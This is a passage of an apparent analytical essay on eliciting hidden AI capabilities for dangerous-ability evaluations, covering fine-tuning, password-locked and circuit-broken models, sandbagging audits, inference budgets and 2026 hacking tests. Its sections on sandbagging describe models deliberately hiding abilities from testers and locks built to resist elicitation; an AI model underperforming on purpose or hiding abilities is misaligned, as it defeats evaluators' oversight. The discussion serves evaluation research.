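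Searches over code make this boundary less sharp. Every future scaffold is a program, so in principle it already lies within the space that *HarnessFlow* searches. But with a limited budget, the search can only test programs that a coding model proposes, and those are likely to resemble programs it has seen. PaLM 2-L's move from "The answer is" to "Let's do it:" shows that a search can leave the family it started in when a better one differs by only a few words. It is much less certain that a search can also reach something as different as Voyager's library of stored programs without anyone suggesting it. Better proposing models may make such large changes more common.

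Gwern's maxim is correct that a failed search can't prove a model lacks an ability, but a developer deciding whether to release the model can still learn a lot from one. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their search would find it 90% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the search would find the ability just half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 33%.

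The developer therefore needs to know how often its search succeeds. It could run the search on older models and count how many of their known abilities it finds, provided that nobody has tuned the search to those abilities. But people found all of those abilities with existing strategies, so the count excludes abilities that only a future kind of strategy will reveal. The true chance of missing something is higher than the developer's estimate by an unknown amount.

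## Fine-tuning as a substitute for searching through prompts

A tester who suspects that a model can do some task can fine-tune the model on solved examples and then test it on new problems, instead of searching for a prompt that brings out the ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous abilities, according to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024).

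However, fine-tuning can also teach a model something it could not do before. The fine-tuned model's performance is informative about the original model only if revealing an existing ability takes little training and creating a new one takes much more. Similarly, someone who spoke French as a child may become fluent again after a few days in Paris, while a beginner needs years.

### Telling a revealed ability from a new one

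Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two cases. One model may have a hidden ability and another may lack it entirely, yet both can score zero before training and 90% after it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb from the examples on the way. Just before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The tester then subtracts the average loss of the finished model on new examples, and adds up the differences:

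EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before training on it, *L* is the finished model's average loss, and EDL is the excess description length in bits.

Suppose a model guesses on a test with four options per question, which gives it a loss of 2 bits per question, and training lowers this to 0.2 bits. If the loss drops after five examples and stays there, the EDL is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits, and the model probably had the ability already. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over 2,000 examples, it averages 0.9 bits above its final value, so the EDL is 1,800 bits and the model probably learned the ability during training.

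A quick improvement during fine-tuning can mislead. Donoway and colleagues warn that models often learn the format of an answer early in training, which is separate from acquiring an ability. A model that has only learned to reply with a single letter may look as if it has suddenly mastered the subject. Someone also has to decide how many bits are too many for fine-tuning to count as revealing an existing ability.

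The distinction also matters in practice because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one requires more information and so is a higher and more predictable barrier.

### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models that are known to have them. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could measure how much of that score a method recovered without the password.

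Researchers hid four abilities in models of about 7 billion parameters: writing code, solving mathematical problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU questions (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects). On the tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a long one.

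Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. When the researchers locked both code and mathematics in one model, training it on examples of one restored its ability in the other. This was mostly true even when each subject had a different password.

These results support only half of the assumption, because every locked model had the ability to begin with. Testing the other half requires a model that lacks the ability. The experiment includes a rough version of this test, though the researchers did not design it for that purpose. Pythia-1B, the weak model that the locked models imitated in mathematics, had itself been trained to copy the strong model's answers to about 1,250 problems, a tenth of the total, and it remained very bad at mathematics. But Pythia-1B is also much smaller than the locked models, so the comparison doesn't show how many examples a larger model without the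 ability would need.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their level with the password, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic report on Claude 3, which tested for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on answers from an earlier Claude. Even good examples fell short when the model had to explain mistakes in code, probably because it could not imitate the reference explanations well.

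Testers who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. In the simplest version, the researchers had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and ran this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in code and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A model locked to produce random tokens gave no answers that training could reinforce.

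*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder test of the method. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some of them trained to sandbag, which means to hide their ability during a test. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. Using prompting, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly. But training on a single correct example of the test task brought every sandbagger up to its full performance.

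Even then, the second team classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. These increases are false positives in a test for sandbagging, but they are still useful for measuring what a model can do, because they show that its first score was too low.

### Locks that fine-tuning did not open

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of bringing out hidden abilities in models with two kinds of lock. The first was a password lock. The second added "circuit-breaking", which trains the model so that its internal activity, as well as its output, changes when the password is missing. According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning both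 worked, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, failed.

Le and colleagues then built eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the difference between scores with and without the password. Their own form of steering did about as well. It sets one component of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a fixed adjustment. Testers therefore need some honest behaviour to copy. In one test without access to the password, the method recovered only about 28%.

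With circuit-breaking added, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since it answered almost as well as before when given the password.

Another replication got almost the opposite result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of locked Mistral model as the Elicitation Game. The table gives the models' accuracy, averaged over five runs for the trained models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The last row shows the paper's own method, which trains only the few components whose activity changes most when the model hides its ability.

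| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training selected components | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, a prompt with five examples worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning. The results also varied widely between runs. For the locked base model, full fine-tuning averaged 28.2% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a tester who ran it once could have got a score far above or below the average.

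The choice of examples may explain part of the difference between the two replications. Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from MMLU, whereas the Elicitation Game's models hide answers to a test of hazardous knowledge. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not improve its performance on tasks where it was. This is consistent with the finding that training on mathematics examples recovered a model's coding ability, because that model was sandbagging on both.

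Testers who fine-tune therefore still have to search, though they choose among a smaller number of examples, training lengths and methods instead of an enormous number of wordings, and they can still choose badly. Each of the first three methods in the table fell at least 30 points short of the best result on one or more models, so a tester who relied on only one of them could have badly underestimated an ability.

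Artificial locks may also be easier to overcome than the failures in ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues found that on two of their four tasks, a little training on the weak model's *bad* answers slightly raised accuracy, which suggests that almost any change to the model weakens the lock. Small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. They also expect an ability to be less prominent inside a model that was never trained to show it on cue. The failure to elicit step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 before its release was accidental, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their results are less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate ones.

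### Large gains in ordinary models from very little training

Evidence from released models is closer to the historical cases, but nobody knows for certain what these models could do before fine-tuning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. They trained it on 1,000 questions with the reasoning written out, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. With a technique called budget forcing, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

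Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop, a program adds "Wait" to its text, and the model continues. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong US high-school students, from 50% to 57%. That is two more of the test's 30 problems, so most of the model's performance did not come from budget forcing.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason was latent in the model's parameters. That is plausible, since a thousand examples can cover very little of mathematics. But the examples also gave the model long, carefully selected reasoning to imitate, and a tester would need a source of such reasoning to repeat the experiment on a new model.

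*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a similar result with an even smaller training set. A model attempted a single problem repeatedly and was rewarded for correct answers. This improved its mathematics as much as training on thousands of problems did. The gains continued after the model had mastered the problem, and extended to other subjects. One problem cannot teach a model all of this, so the paper concludes that the ability was already "buried in the base model".

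*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that training on one example worked only on tasks that suited what the model could already do. On difficult logic problems outside the model's strengths, the improvement was minimal. This is what one would expect if a tiny amount of training can reveal abilities but not create them, and it is the best support here for the second half of the assumption. It also means that when training on one example fails, the model may lack the ability or may just need more training to bring it out.

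### Better sampling without any training

Other researchers obtained comparable gains without changing the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how a program picks answers from a base model. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and samples in proportion to the result, which favours answers that are probable as a whole. By contrast, testers who want more predictable answers ordinarily lower the "temperature", which favours probable tokens each time the software picks one.

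The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning has a probability of 60% and leads to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 10%. The second has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. Raising the probabilities of the first token to the fourth power gives the first beginning an 84% chance, but raising the probabilities of the complete answers to the fourth power gives the second beginning a 98% chance. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes the new method as favouring tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many mediocre ones.

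A program cannot list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the more probable versions. They report that a base model using this method did about as well as one trained by a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes better, when each gave a single final answer per problem. The method needs neither solved examples nor a way to check answers, so testers could use it on tasks where they have no training data. A faster version, *Power-SMC* (2026), equalled or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

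It did not help on harder problems with a small model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried it on Qwen3-4B-Base.

| AIME problems | Most probable token every time | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |

The share of responses that never reached a final answer also rose, from 12.2% to 22.4%. On problems that the model rarely solves, favouring its most probable answers may just reinforce its usual mistakes.

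### Whether reinforcement learning reveals or adds

Researchers disagree about how far such results generalise. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. It compared base models with their trained versions using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 80%, which would look like a new ability to anyone who tested each model only once.

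The paper concludes that the base models could already produce all the reasoning that the trained models used. On certain problems, only the base model ever found a correct solution, so the trained models had lost some of the reasoning that the base models could produce.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an exception. Its method first has a model attempt problems repeatedly to find those at or beyond the limit of what it can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. In Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts as well as the share solved in one. The two papers are compatible because reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can only reward solutions the model already finds, while a teacher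 can supply new ones.

Requiring only one success in 256 attempts is also a lenient test of ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Neither that program nor a model that finds a solution once in 256 attempts has the capability in the sense used here, unless something can pick out the right attempt.

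Testers don't always have to settle whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or created a new one. If a small, cheap round of training produces a dangerous ability, and people outside the company will be able to do that training, the developer has to plan for the ability either way. The distinction matters more when the public can only send prompts. A fine-tuned model's score then suggests what users might one day achieve with a clever enough prompt, but it may be higher than any prompt could reach.

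### What fine-tuning would have shown about GPT-3

OpenAI had GPT-3's parameters and could have used this approach in the spring of 2020. In the closest experiment to this, published in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of written solutions from GSM8K. The model solved about 33% of the test problems, or 55% when a second model checked its solutions.

Even the later text-davinci-002 solved only 15.6% of the word problems when its prompt included eight examples with answers but no reasoning. So fine-tuning would have shown that GPT-3 was much better at word problems than standard few-shot tests suggested, even if nobody had discovered chain-of-thought prompting.

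Cobbe and colleagues used thousands of examples, which is more than "a little training", so their result alone leaves open the possibility that they taught GPT-3 to reason. The results with prompts make that less likely, because adding the reasoning to eight examples in the prompt raised the original GPT-3's MultiArith score from 8.1% to 44.3% without any training. The model must already have had much of the ability. A few dozen worked solutions might have been enough to bring it out, though the experiments with locked models are only weak evidence for that.

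Testers would still have had to choose the right training data. If they had fine-tuned GPT-3 on questions followed directly by their answers, its scores might have stayed low. But training on written solutions required less originality than inventing a new prompt, because researchers had done it with earlier models. A competent tester who wanted to measure the limit of GPT-3's mathematical ability therefore had good reason to try it.

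GSM8K did not exist yet, so OpenAI would have had to use older collections of solutions or pay people to write new ones. That would have cost more than trying 20 prompts on 50 problems each, but it would have been less risky, because most of the 20 prompts would probably have failed.

### What testers need before they can fine-tune

Fine-tuning brings out a model's ability in a chosen task and perhaps in closely related ones, so someone has to name the task first. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on mathematics, for example, would not have revealed that it could write web pages. The method works well for checking a short list of feared abilities, such as attacking computer systems, but is poorly suited to finding unexpected ones. It also helps when a developer names an ability but tests it in the wrong format.

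Testers also need good examples or a reliable way to recognise success. Both are easy to get for school mathematics, but few people can produce good demonstrations of a long computer attack. If a model is better at a task than the people or models that write its examples, training it to imitate them may make it look worse than it is. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem only if the model sometimes achieves a success that can be rewarded, and it may never do so on a task that takes a hundred correct steps.

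Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or a scaffold. Training GPT-4 to write better answers about Minecraft would not have shown what it could do in Voyager, because much of that performance came from the scaffold. Testers can fine-tune a model inside a scaffold, but they have to build or choose the scaffold first. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model at all, or can do so only through a service that limits the kind of training, as METR found with GPT-4.

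Fine-tuning is least certain to recover abilities that have been deliberately hidden. Someone who controls a model's training can use circuit-breaking to make an ability much harder to recover while leaving it usable for people with the password. Taylor and colleagues still recommend training on the test task as a precaution against sandbagging. But they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals, which might adapt to resist the training.

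## The argument that better effort would have been enough

A developer may not need to try every elicitation strategy to find most of what its model can do. The best-known discoveries came from ordinary methods that took little effort to try, such as rewording a prompt, requesting a web page, asking the model to write out its reasoning, or returning error messages to it in a loop. Developers also had better access than the users who made these discoveries, because they could fine-tune the model, query its base version and run as many tests as they could pay for. If each additional method adds less than the one before, a well-funded team that applies the known methods should get close to the model's true level of ability.

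### What known methods cost and what they add

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten extra points in school mathematics may be a bigger or smaller step than ten points on a quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a given method, this is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute (the computation used to train it) to get the same improvement without the method.

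Suppose a developer's models gain 20 points on a test each time the developer multiplies training compute by ten. One model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 54% when the prompt contains solved examples. To reach 54% with the plain prompt, the developer would need 10^(14/20) times as much training compute, or about five times. The examples therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of five on this test.

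In one real case, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to check GPT-3's solutions to word problems. With this checker, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better than the 175-billion-parameter version did with fine-tuning alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version took 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the checker improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. The table gives some of their other estimates.

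| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times as much |
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 on one set of questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
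| Checking 100 solutions with a second model | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times as much |
| Instruction training | over 3,900 at following instructions, nothing on many language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the methods in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000.

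The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments, and people who invent a method tend to report the tests on which it does well. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. A simple formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods in mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their estimates look implausible.

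The compute figures also leave out labour. In one project, people judged 800,000 separate steps of reasoning to train a better checker. The training took about 0.001% of the original compute, but at five seconds per step, the judging would have taken more than 1,100 hours. The figures also cover only applying a method that someone has already invented. They support the view that testers had the resources to use the methods that existed at release, but not that they could have invented the later ones with those resources.

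Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when a developer applies several methods to the same task. If they didn't, five methods that each equal a fivefold increase in training compute would together equal a 3,125-fold increase. The researchers had too little data to test this, but their suspicion fits METR's experience with GPT-4, where months of public progress in agent design improved little on a simple agent. But larger models often gain more from a given method than smaller ones do, so a method that didn't help last year's model may still be worth testing on this year's.

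### Six days of work on GPT-4o

Results on the earlier ARC-AGI benchmark show how much one person can add to a model's score. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 5% of 100 unpublished puzzles when simply asked for the answers.

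Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did his six days of work on the puzzles in June 2024, about a month after GPT-4o's release. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle. His scaffold tested every program on the example grids and had the model repair the most promising failures. This solved 43% of the unpublished puzzles and 42% of a public set, less than the 50% Greenblatt reported in his own post.

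Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like his would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so each doubling would add about 2.7 points. The first few thousand programs therefore raised accuracy at far less expense than later ones would, and a tester who stopped there would have missed only the further gains that a very rich user could get by the same method.

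How much of the 43% reflects GPT-4o's own ability is debatable. Entries to a 2020 competition together solved 49% of a different hidden set by searching through simple programs by brute force, without any language model. Greenblatt's method also depends on the example grids, which let a scaffold reject most wrong programs automatically. An attacker can similarly check a hacking program by running it, but has no comparably easy way to check a plan to make a weapon.

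OpenAI could have found this result before releasing GPT-4o. The puzzles dated from 2019, and Greenblatt had no special access. The general method had been public since at least 2022, when the developers of AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems, had it write thousands of candidate programs and discarded those that failed the example tests. Davidson and colleagues note that a small version of AlphaCode given a million attempts per problem beat a version given 1,000 attempts, even though the second version was trained with about 100 times as much compute.

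### How much a larger budget adds

A model can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt instead of many short ones. Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or actions, assuming that more would not change the result much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular tested this assumption in March 2026, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. With up to 50 million tokens per attempt, agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the first 10 million. The average attempt cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

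The assumption was reasonable for earlier models, which often got stuck and wasted extra tokens, but AISI and Irregular found that it began to fail with models released in November 2025. A team that based its token limits on earlier models would therefore have underestimated the newer ones. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

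A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to roughly 14.

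McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at other subjects too, giving six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and letting them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average improvement from exceeding the budgets that evaluators normally use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
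|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The gains also depend on the feedback the model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure counts an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. Users who don't know the answer to an expert question would gain less, because they can't give this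 feedback or pick out the correct answer. A hacker, though, usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

An ordinary test on the medical conversations in HealthBench already comes close to the most that these methods can achieve. Even a large test of hacking does not, since all ten models that AISI ran on its hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

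If a model keeps improving as its budget grows, it has no single true level of capability for testers to measure, so the developer has to decide whose budget to test at. At $10 per attempt, even a small criminal group could afford hundreds of attempts at 50 million tokens each, so a hacking test that stops at 2.5 million is too weak. The developer may not be able to afford a test at a government's budget. AISI hopes to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, much as others have forecast rare behaviours from small samples.

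### Whether testers have better access than the public

A developer has better access to its model than any user, but the people who test the model may not. The Alignment Research Center, for example, had much less access to GPT-4 than OpenAI did, and OpenAI then released a finished version that the Center had never tested. Testers inside a company may also lack relevant information if they don't ask the colleagues who prepared the training data.

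The public also has more time. Twenty testers working full time for six months put in about 20,000 hours. If 100,000 users each spend one hour on unusual experiments, that is nearly five times as much. This comparison exaggerates the public's advantage, because users spend many of those hours repeating what others have done, and testers can automate much of their own work. But automation helps least with finding a new kind of task or strategy.

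Outside testers' limited access and time are partly the developer's choice, since a developer willing to delay the release can give them more of both.

### Hacking abilities found before release in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found dangerous hacking abilities in new models before making them generally available. In the weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

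*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to help secure important software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic chose this over a general release because, in internal tests, the model could turn flaws into working attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. This worried the company more than the model's ability to find the flaws.

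In AISI's independent tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also gave it "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

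Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. One of their arguments, reported by the research organisation Epoch AI, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model, but testing had still revealed a real ability, which AISI confirmed with tasks of its own.

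Even these tests did not measure the model's full ability. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. It also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack aimed at industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

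A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. These results do not show that the first test was badly done, because the model had changed. But anyone who took the April result as a lasting limit of "Mythos Preview" would have been wrong within weeks, because the name also covered the newer version.

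In August 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, reserves that level for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

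After further tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had already slowed the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards it added might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

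It is too early to judge how complete the tests of Astra were. GPT-4 had been out for 13 months when researchers reported that it could exploit known vulnerabilities as an agent. By early October 2026, Astra had been available for about five weeks.

### Whether success depends on knowing what to look for

Someone who doubts that effort is enough can reply that hacking ability was easy to find because evaluators were already looking for it. Shevlane and colleagues had named attacks on computer systems as a danger in 2023, and AISI had been testing for them since the same year. Evaluators had large collections of tasks that a program could score. Each new model also did better than the last, so they could expect further improvement. None of this was true of GPT-4's ability to identify the author of a draft.

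One answer is that a release decision depends mostly on a short list of dangers, so a developer that searches thoroughly for those can miss thousands of harmless abilities and still make a sound decision.

That answer works only if the list is complete and the testers cover the ways each danger could appear. In Song and colleagues' Morse code example, bombs were surely on the developer's list, but requests in Morse code apparently were not among its tests.

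The successes of 2026 also involved very strong abilities, which are easier to find than weak ones. Suppose that 60% of reasonable set-ups would reveal a strong ability and only 5% would reveal a weak one. Testers who try three set-ups at random would miss the strong ability about 6% of the time and the weak one about 86% of the time. The ability to find thousands of flaws in a few weeks is probably closer to the strong one in this example.

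The negative results are harder to check. OpenAI tested earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated them "High", one level below Critical. The Astra finding shows that OpenAI's tests can produce a Critical rating, but not how often they would miss a model that had only just reached that level. The best evidence would come from another team seriously trying to raise the scores of a model rated below the Critical threshold.

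### Margins for what the tests miss

METR's March 2024 guidelines for correcting an agent's easily fixed failures include a check of this kind. Testers first improve their agent on a set of practice tasks and then run it on a separate set for the final score. They sort the agent's failures into three groups and treat each differently:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. Testers repair these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
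- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to overcome them on the practice tasks but leave any that remain in the final test.
- **Trade-offs** are failures whose fix would cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes. Testers may treat these in either way, provided that they made a reasonable effort on the practice tasks.

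METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is plausible. At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score. Project Naptime and Palisade in effect did this for earlier hacking tests, and both found large improvements that the first testers had missed.

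METR called its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Whether testers class a failure as spurious or real also depends on what they know. In early 2020, a tester would probably have classed GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes as real failures, because step-by-step prompting was not yet an obvious fix.

A safety margin is meant to cover such mistakes. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers introduce safeguards before a model's measured ability reaches the level they consider dangerous. They cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and counted a danger threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

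Compute-equivalent gain can help estimate how large the margin should be. Suppose the invented developer's models gain 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and a score of 60% would be dangerous. If the developer expects a new method worth a fivefold increase in compute before its next test, that method could add 14 points, so it should introduce safeguards once a model scores 46%. If it expects two such methods and their gains multiply, they could add 28 points, and the limit falls to 32%. With diminishing returns, the right limit is between 32% and 46%.

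Nobody knows in advance how large the margin should be, and a margin meant for future inventions may already be needed to cover shortfalls in the testing itself. If testers stop a hacking agent at 2.5 million tokens when attackers can run it for 50 million, that difference alone could use up the whole margin. Applying known methods thoroughly reduces the uncertainty, but it doesn't tell a developer how much remains.

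### Standing in for the whole research community

No test team can match the combined ingenuity of everyone who will work with a model after its release. Davidson and colleagues point out that very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many more people can afford to improve one with prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. To test for these improvements before release, a developer would have to predict what thousands of researchers and hobbyists might invent over several years. AutoGPT, Voyager and Medprompt all came from people outside the team that tested GPT-4.

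Testers don't have to predict all of this if they can test again. The people most likely to misuse a model generally don't invent new methods. They can use what researchers publish, but so can the developer's testers. A team that repeats its tests every few months with the latest scaffolds and prompts only has to do better than the likely attackers, and its safety margin only has to cover the months until the next test.

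Repeat tests are useful only if the developer can act on the results. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for dangerous uses, block a new technique, restrict access or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such monitoring could reduce the need for large safety margins and exhaustive tests before release. Monitoring would not stop the first person who discovers a dangerous method and keeps it secret.

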